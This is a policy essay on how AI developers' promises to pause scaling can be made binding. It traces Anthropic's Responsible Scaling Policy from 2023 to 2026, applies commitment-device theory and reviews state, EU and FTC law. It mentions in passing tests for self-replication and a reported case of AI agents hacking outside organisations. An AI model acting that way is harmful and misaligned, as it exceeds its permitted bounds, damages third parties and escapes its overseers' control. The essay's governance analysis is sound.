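# How to make AI developers' promises to pause binding and credible

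## What a pause commitment is, and how the best-known one was withdrawn

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop training, using or releasing more capable models once a stated condition holds. Developers began making these promises in 2023. Nobody knew then which future models would be dangerous, but a company could decide what it would do if one was, before it faced the losses from stopping.

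The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most prominent. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks rest largely on if-then rules. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company has to protect it better before continuing, with filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). A pause commitment applies when those protections are not ready. The frameworks began as voluntary, but lawmakers in California and New York have started to require them.

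An outsider who wants to rely on a pause commitment needs to find six things in it:

1. The trigger, which is the condition that obliges the developer to pause.
2. The activity that stops. A company that holds back a release while it trains the successor has paused rather little.
3. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred.
4. The resumption condition, or what the developer must show before the paused work may restart.
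5. How the terms can change, and whose consent a change needs.
6. The remedy for breach: who can act on one, and what the developer then loses.

### The promise of 2023

The best-known pause commitment dates from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided. Each level required containment measures, mostly security, before training went further, and deployment measures before anyone used the model.

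Anthropic therefore promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressing the British government's agenda on the subject, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The promise included fairly detailed rules for testing. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique.) It designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore face the next after at most a fourfold increase, before reaching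 the sixfold increase at which the danger began.

If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the test proved overcautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", during which customers would keep the models they already had.

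Two passages dealt with rivals. In the first, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and a footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. If rivals' models pose a danger, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The second passage allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would take this step only in consultation with governments.

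### Two and a half years of revision

Anthropic lists the later changes in a changelog at the end of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026). In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it kept the pledge but made the trigger less strict. It replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough from the threshold, dropped the sixfold buffer, extended the three-month interval to six months, and changed self-replication from a trigger to a "checkpoint" that prompted more study. In version 2.1, released in March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below. Less than two months later, it activated its level 3 protections for the first time.

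None of this changed the central pledge. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously promised to make its own models acceptably safe whether or not its rivals did the same. The new version has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the demanding safety standards in the industry column and wrote of that column's contents that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

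Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets targets that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades itself on them. These goals can lead to real work, but missing one does not require the company to stop anything. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one goal, an in-house method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, in October 2026, almost three months early.

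Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead, and the procedure sets no level of risk at which they must refuse. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models pose anyway (known as marginal risk), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect part of the board, must also approve it. Anthropic's 2023 footnote had tried to rule out much the same argument.

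### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties from experience. First, the thresholds had proved far vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were out by the time it ended. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the government action that Anthropic had hoped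 its thresholds would prompt did not come. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research institute, which called the standard needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons is the most serious. A company that promises to wait for protections it cannot build alone must rely on others to help build them, and may wait indefinitely. Vagueness is a weaker reason, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it already applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was manageable at level 3. At a level whose safeguards do not exist, the same precaution means stopping, which is the situation the pledge was meant for. Anthropic could also have nominally kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely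 that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

### The appendix on competitors

What remains of the duty to pause is in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic makes three promises there, each tied to a finding about other companies.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make this argument for their own, it will delay until its safety matches theirs. If a single competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but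 will not necessarily delay.

Neither duty to delay applies when several companies are close together at the frontier and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are safe. This large gap covers the racing situation that people worry about most. Anthropic also warns that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

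Anthropic amended the text four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, added a statement that the appendix does not prevent other precautions. In the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Its policy page says this was already true and the change only made it clearer. The statement leaves Anthropic free to pause but does not require it to. Anthropic has since used that freedom to hold back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

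The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the threshold is met either by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a ninefold gain in all. At twice that pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic also specified that a steady or slowing overall pace does not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

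Version 3.4 was still the policy on 12 November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own account, the threshold had been met. In a securities filing two days earlier, the company had "made a determination" to that effect, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The evaluation nonprofit METR had earlier found it plausible that the models of mid-July already met the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

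Under the 2023 scheme, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards meant a pause. Under the appendix, it is only half of a condition, and the other half concerns rivals. Even the first half may not be met, because the appendix refers to a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic had written a day before the filing that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not qualify. The company said it was "evaluating the implications".

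### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say it did, and the 2023 wording gives them considerable support. Anthropic wrote "commit", advertised the commitment to a government, and promised to arrange its finances around it. It imagined loosening the commitment substantially if a rogue state were about to cause a catastrophe. The possibility that commercial rivals might later pull ahead is a much more ordinary reason.

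Anthropic replies that the policy was always open to revision, and the text also supports this. Anthropic introduced version 1.0 as a framework "that will evolve over time", and the board could approve changes. The emergency passage begins "we could envisage", which reads more like an example than a limit on the board's power. In version 3.0, the company repeated that it had "always intended for our RSP to be a living document".

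The reply seems right on procedure, since a board that can amend a policy can remove the pause from it. But that means the 2023 pledge was a statement of what Anthropic intended at the time, and would last only as long as the intention did. Some critics had thought so well before the rewrite, and had objected that the company presented the policy as stricter than it was.

The research organisation GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a fair defence of the withdrawal, but it assumes that the promise would have failed when it was needed. Anthropic's chief executive has since been blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in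 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he favoured slowing down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which makes the decision depend on the company's own beliefs.

### The 2023 text against the six items

Version 1.0 was firmer than its successor on three of the six items: the trigger, the activity that stops and the resumption condition. The two versions differ little on the other three, which are the items where an outsider would most need something to rely on.

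| Item | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests for level 3 at set intervals; level 4 undefined | A highly capable model, plus a finding about rivals |
| Activity that stops | Training and deployment of new models | Development and deployment, "as needed" |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Resumption condition | Next level defined, its containment measures in place | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or loss of the lead |
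| Changing the terms | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same |
| Remedy for breach | None beyond internal reporting | None beyond internal reporting and correction |

Anthropic's policy had no remedy. A staff member would report deficiencies to the board and the Trust each quarter, and employees would eventually get a way to complain anonymously, but the policy set no penalty for Anthropic if it kept training despite a warning. It also had no independent decider, since Anthropic itself ran the tests, judged whether a test had been overcautious, and wrote the definition of the next level that it would then have to satisfy. The trigger was complete for only one level.

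The commitment included an amendment rule that allowed the board to undo its other terms. The board had to consult the Trust but did not need its consent, and it could apply a change as soon as it published it. It could therefore rewrite a trigger that was about to take effect.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses: it had finished a round of tests three days late, swapped some test tasks without updating the policy, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability from some tests, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, which may well be true, and in three of the four cases it revised the policy's wording to deal with the problem. The late tests led to a longer testing interval. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since no one outside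 the company could have compiled it. But the same people would also have been the ones to find, assess and excuse a skipped pause.

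## Five tests of whether a promise binds, from economics and political science

Anthropic may have meant its 2023 pledge, but even a sincere promise can fail if the developer's incentives change before it has to keep it. While the condition for pausing is a distant possibility, a developer benefits from people believing that it would pause. Safety-minded researchers may join it, and officials may worry about it less. By the time the condition is met, the developer has already had those benefits and faces only the losses from stopping.

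Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott analyzed it for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of two papers for which they shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want houses there, so it says it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. A law against building houses there would have prevented this.

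The general argument needs only two periods, in which the government sets policies π₁ and π₂ and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. People choose x₁ partly based on what they expect π₂ to be, so the best plan accounts for both what π₂ does in the second period and how expecting it changes x₁. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so a government that chooses again ignores the effect on x₁ and usually picks a different π₂. The two choices are the same only if x₁ does not depend on π₂ or makes no difference to the result.

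Kydland and Prescott stressed that a government can weigh the entire future at every step and still have this problem, so replacing it with wiser people does not help. Fischer (1988) pointed out that before 1977, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always do what the rule required. Anthropic's current statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" has the same appeal, since it leaves the company free to pause, but nobody else can count on it to do so.

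A developer that is frightened enough by its own model will stop without having promised to. A promise is useful when pausing is against the developer's interests at the time. It then needs a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that either makes breaking the promise impossible or leaves the developer worse off for breaking it.

### Putting money at stake

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic example. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay $20,000 and does not believe he will stop at $16,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can see that he would walk away.

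The bet binds the buyer because the penalty is larger than $4,000, the most he could gain by giving way. If he had bet only $3,000, he would still have been willing to pay up to $17,000.

Schelling also found a weakness in the arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party would probably accept, since otherwise the buyer pays $16,000 and the third party gets nothing. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that it is too hard to bring them all into the negotiation, or with a specialist firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

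*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines how businesses use "hostages" to support exchange. For example, a supplier asked to build a factory for a single customer can require the customer to put up part of the money, which the customer loses if it leaves. An AI developer could similarly offer a forfeitable stake, which is money or property that it loses to someone else if it breaks its promise.

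In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a stake of this kind on smokers. On the Philippine island of Mindanao, a bank's staff approached 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that they could pay into for six months but not withdraw from. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed up. The average customer put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

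The bank tested people again after a year, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test, so the offer raised quitting by more than a third. But 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits.

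Two features weakened the contract. First, customers set their own stakes, and 90% opened the account with the minimum, about $1. Those who later failed also paid in less often, but this does not prove that a larger stake would have made them quit, since the keenest quitters may simply have saved more. Second, the bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, although a few days without smoking could be enough to pass. A developer that sets its own stake and knows the inspection date could likewise risk very little money or comply only around the inspection.

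Stakes suit companies better than smokers in one respect. A smoker who relapses is often giving in to a craving against his own judgement, while a developer that broke a pause would more likely have calculated that it was worth it. A large enough penalty changes that calculation.

### Staking a reputation

Most pause commitments have nothing behind them except the developer's reputation. Political scientists have studied whether reputation is enough to make governments' threats credible. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands by ensuring that backing down would hurt them later, for example by angering their own voters. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation can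 do both, because it costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely, which makes fighting more attractive.

An AI developer that spends heavily on safety research has sunk a cost. The spending is some evidence that the developer cares about safety, but it does little to change the later decision about pausing, because the money is gone either way. To tie its hands, the developer needs to face a loss if it doesn't pause when the trigger condition is met.

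Voters do seem to impose such a loss on leaders. In survey experiments reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) found that people disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down. Disapproval grew with how far the leader had escalated and was especially clear among politically active citizens. But as Trager objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Tomz did not compare this loss with what a leader would lose by going to war. A leader may lose some approval by backing down and still prefer that to a war. Similarly, embarrassment would hold a developer to its promise only if it hurt the developer more than pausing would.

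Evidence about companies is less encouraging. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. 88 firms missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) let theirs disappear. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. A summary by the researchers, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes and no significant rise in critical shareholder proposals. The researchers suspect hardly anyone noticed. Journalists mostly reported results that the firms themselves had disclosed.

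AI developers get far more attention than the average firm with a carbon target, and the press and critics noticed when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. A resulting financial loss is harder to find. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was 13 times that of the same period in 2025, and reached $17 billion in the third quarter, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue might have grown faster with the pledge intact, and the company may have lost some staff it wanted to keep, but any loss of customers was too small to show in these figures.

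Reputation also tends to fail when the stakes are highest. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explained why early modern kings often defaulted on their debts in wartime. A king normally repaid so that he could borrow again, but when a war threatened his survival, future loans mattered much less to him than money now. A developer that thinks it is about to lose a decisive race has a similar reason to break its promise to pause.

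### Giving someone else the decision

A promiser can also hand the decision to someone with different goals. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed this for inflation. A government is tempted to let prices rise in order to create jobs, but because everyone expects this, prices rise and no jobs are created. Rogoff showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The equivalent in an AI company is a veto holder, a person or body other than management with the legal power to stop a training run or release. A veto holder who does not share in the profits is less tempted to continue.

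Experience with central banks broadly supports the idea. In the 1970s and 1980s, rich countries whose central banks were more independent of politicians tended to have lower inflation. Critics replied that this correlation proves little, because a country whose citizens hate inflation may both protect its central bank and keep prices stable for other reasons. Legal independence also does not stop politicians from pressuring the bank.

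North and Weingast described a broader version, in which institutions constrain the ruler. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. After the year, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. In 1624 the Crown lowered the rate to 8% without asking the lenders, and it did not repay them until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 put a new king on the throne under tighter limits, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter its agreements, and Parliament represented the people with money to lend. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and judges became independent of the king. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between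 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

Later historians have challenged the story. Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment* found that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high for decades after 1688, and even rose. Other critics argued that the most important reforms came gradually, before the revolution. Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defended 1688 as a turning point, but credited a different set of reforms. The fall in interest rates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The case still shows that clear terms were not enough under the old arrangement, because James I could rewrite his lenders' contract whenever he liked. If the critics are right about the timing, a developer that adopts good institutions should not expect people to trust it immediately either.

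### The five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any pause commitment.

1. *Can outsiders see a breach?* Schelling advised attaching a threat to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. The Philippine bank tested for nicotine and did not ask how hard its customers had tried. For a developer, the visible act might be a training run above a stated size.
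2. *Can someone outside the developer declare the breach?* People who judge their own promises can usually find a reading under which they kept them. Schelling thought a threat should leave as little room for judgement as possible, because others discount it for every loophole they can see.
3. *Does a breach cost the developer more than it gains?* The house buyer's $5,000 bet passes, and a $3,000 bet would not.
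4. *Are the terms beyond the developer's power to waive?* James I's loan fails here. So does a bet that the other side can pay to cancel.
5. *Does the promise survive rivals who carry on?* Rivals who keep training raise the price of pausing, and may make the developer fear for its survival. The penalty has to be large enough for that case too, unless the developer signs an agreement that binds it only once enough rivals have joined.

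Anthropic's 2023 pledge failed on outside judgement and on waiver, and had only reputation to make a breach costly.

The tests depend on one another. Even a huge penalty deters little if nobody can detect the breach, or if the only person entitled to act on it works for the developer. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Without it, nobody could safely lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. A developer that writes a pledge nobody can sue over avoids the burden of being sued, but gives up the credibility that comes with it.

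### How large the penalty must be

A short formula combines the first three tests. A developer that cares only about money will keep a pause if

G < p × q × F + R

where G is what it gains by breaking the pause, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, q is the chance of punishment once they have, F is the penalty, and R is the loss of reputation it expects. The right-hand side is the expected cost of a breach. Rearranged, the condition says that F must be larger than (G − R) ÷ (p × q).

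This example uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, but the other inputs are assumptions. Suppose a developer gains a fifth of that revenue, or $3.4 billion, by breaking a pause for one quarter. Suppose also that p × q is 0.5, about the product of a 70% chance of detection and a 70% chance of punishment, and that R is zero, as it seems to have been for most of the firms that missed their carbon targets. Then F must exceed $3.4 billion ÷ 0.5 = $6.8 billion.

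The result depends heavily on how likely detection and punishment are:

| p × q | F must exceed, if R is zero | F must exceed, if R is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 0.5 | $6.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 0.1 | $34 billion | $24 billion |

Better monitoring therefore substitutes for a larger fine, and is probably easier to obtain. Raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty needed to deter a violation by 80%.

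The assumed gain could be too high or too low. Revenue overstates it because serving customers costs money, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company made an operating loss in that quarter. But many costs would continue through a pause. The Associated Press put Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. The gain also depends on how long the pause lasts. If it lasted a year and the gain from breaking it were the same each quarter, G would be $13.6 billion and F would have to exceed $27.2 billion. If a year's delay meant losing the lead permanently, G might be a large part of the company's value.

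That last case is the hardest, because no penalty can take more than the developer has. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it pauses will not worry much about a fine that would also bankrupt it. The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker, but executives would decide whether to pause, while shareholders would bear most of the fine. A penalty that falls partly on the executives could be much smaller and still deter them.

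With a veto, management cannot choose to accept a penalty and continue. The same calculation then applies to the veto holder, who must lose more by approving a dangerous model than by blocking it.

### When the trigger is wrong

A promise that nobody can break is dangerous if its terms are bad. Rogoff's strict central banker keeps inflation down but responds too little when a large shock hits the economy, so employment swings more than it should. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation a weight that is "large, but finite". Svensson argued in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a well-chosen inflation target is better, because it can remove the temptation to inflate without the extra swings in output and unemployment, at least when those do not persist from one period to the next. For a pause commitment, this suggests taking more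 care over the trigger instead of appointing a guardian who always says no.

A trigger can fire on a safe model. Suppose this happens with one safe model in ten, and each false alarm costs the developer a quarter's $3.4 billion before further tests clear the model. The commitment then costs an average of $340 million for every safe model the developer builds. That may be worth paying if the trigger also stops a catastrophe, and the harm from a missed warning is a good reason to accept more false alarms than a central bank would. But the developer has to agree to the terms first, and few companies will risk billions on a test that often flags safe models. Only 11% of the Philippine smokers agreed to risk a few dollars on a test they could pass by quitting.

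Circumstances can also change after the developer has signed. A new safeguard may make the old condition pointless, or a reckless rival may take the lead, so that a pause would mainly remove the more careful company. Schelling warned that people who bind themselves can get stuck in positions that suit nobody. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer wants to change its promise because it has learned something or because the promise has become hard to keep. Anthropic had both kinds of reason in 2026. The vagueness of its tests was new information, but the disadvantage of stopping alone was foreseeable in 2023.

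Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into small steps, because a single enormous punishment is hard to believe when everyone will want to avoid carrying it out. A developer could lose part of its stake for each week that it trains past the trigger. An early mistake would then do limited damage, and outsiders would quickly find out whether anyone enforced the terms.

After 1688 the English Crown could still change its agreements, but only with the consent of a body that represented its lenders. A pause commitment can also allow amendments, provided that the developer needs the consent of someone who would be worse off under a weaker promise, and that no amendment applies to a trigger that has already fired.

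## Making a published pledge enforceable under existing law

When a developer publishes a promise on its website, it usually hasn't promised anything to anyone in particular. Courts enforce contracts, in which each side gives something in return, and a member of the public who reads a safety framework has given the developer nothing. A published pledge becomes a legal duty only if some other law attaches to it. A lawsuit over a broken pause then depends on five steps:

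1. The developer publishes a statement specific enough for a court to tell whether the developer kept it.
2. A statute either requires the developer to follow its published policy or punishes misleading statements.
3. The developer acts against the statement while the statement is still in force.
4. Someone entitled to sue finds out and goes to court.
5. The court imposes a fine, awards money to the people misled, or orders the developer to change its conduct.

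Much of the difficulty is in the third step, because a developer can usually withdraw the statement first.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model (using more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

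The duty to follow the framework gives a pledge legal force. If a developer must stop training under its framework when a model fails a certain test, carrying on breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had traded away the bill's liability provisions before it passed.

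SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and by a large developer about following its own framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). This exception protects a developer that honestly and reasonably misjudged its model from a claim of deception, but it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

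A developer can comply with all of this without promising to pause. It must describe its danger thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses both. It can also choose which document the duty covers. As GovAI noted, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically breach the duty to follow the framework. A false statement in the policy could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

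SB 53's amendment rule is a bigger weakness, because a pause clause binds a developer only until the developer rewrites it. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. It needs no approval and does not have to give advance notice. If a model fails a test on Monday and the framework requires a pause, management can delete that clause on Tuesday and resume training on Wednesday, and the developer will have followed its framework throughout.

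Anthropic withdrew its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published the new text and its reasons, which is all the Act would have required even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework.

SB 53 makes a secret breach riskier. A developer that wants to avoid a pause lawfully has to announce the change to its pledge, and the Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Those employees may be the only people who know that a pause was skipped.

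Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. These are allegations, and a watchdog still has to persuade the Attorney General to sue.

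### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Lawmakers adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A breach may therefore be harder to discover in New York than in California.

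New York has the advantage of a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the Act. The office could perhaps use that power to require clearer frameworks or earlier notice of changes. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law. But these state laws may not last. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a White House executive order that seeks to limit them through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

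### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closer to requiring a pause. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from a model's capabilities or reach. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers that sign it must define in advance which risks they will accept, and may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria. If they don't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, and hold back or withdraw it where necessary.

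Anthropic signed the code, so it still had this duty in Europe after deleting the pause pledge from its own policy. The duty is looser than it sounds because the developer writes the acceptance criteria and is the first to judge whether they are met. The developer can also revise its framework, but must explain the change and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. It may leave the code, but must then show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in another way.

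The code is not law, so the European Commission fines developers for breaching the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to a summary of Euronews reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

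### When breaking a pledge counts as deception

Existing laws against deceiving consumers apply to AI developers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices across the United States. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Only the FTC can sue under this section.

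False statements about the present are the easiest to challenge. If a developer says "we have paused training" when it has not, the FTC needs only to show that training continued. A promise about the future counts as false only if the developer did not intend to keep it when making it, and proving that usually takes internal documents. Without such documents, a case over Anthropic's 2023 pledge would be weak because the company withdrew the pledge openly.

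Customers also have to care about the statement, but a pause mostly protects people who never bought anything from the developer. A defence lawyer could point out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it dropped the pledge. Mealey's (2026) reported that Anthropic has already used a similar defence in a dispute about subscription limits, arguing that its terms would not have misled a reasonable consumer.

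The FTC has sometimes objected when a company changed its policy. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading programmes, for applying a weakened privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. A regulator might argue by analogy that a developer cannot apply a weaker safety policy to a model that met the trigger for a pause under the old one. That would prevent a developer from avoiding the pause by revising its policy, but the argument is untested for AI and the analogy is imperfect, since no customer gave the developer anything in return for the promise to pause.

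The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and a company that violates the order can face very large penalties. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Facebook could not rewrite the order as it could a policy on its own website. An AI developer that settled a deception case by accepting a pause clause would be bound in the same way.

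The FTC is investigating. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

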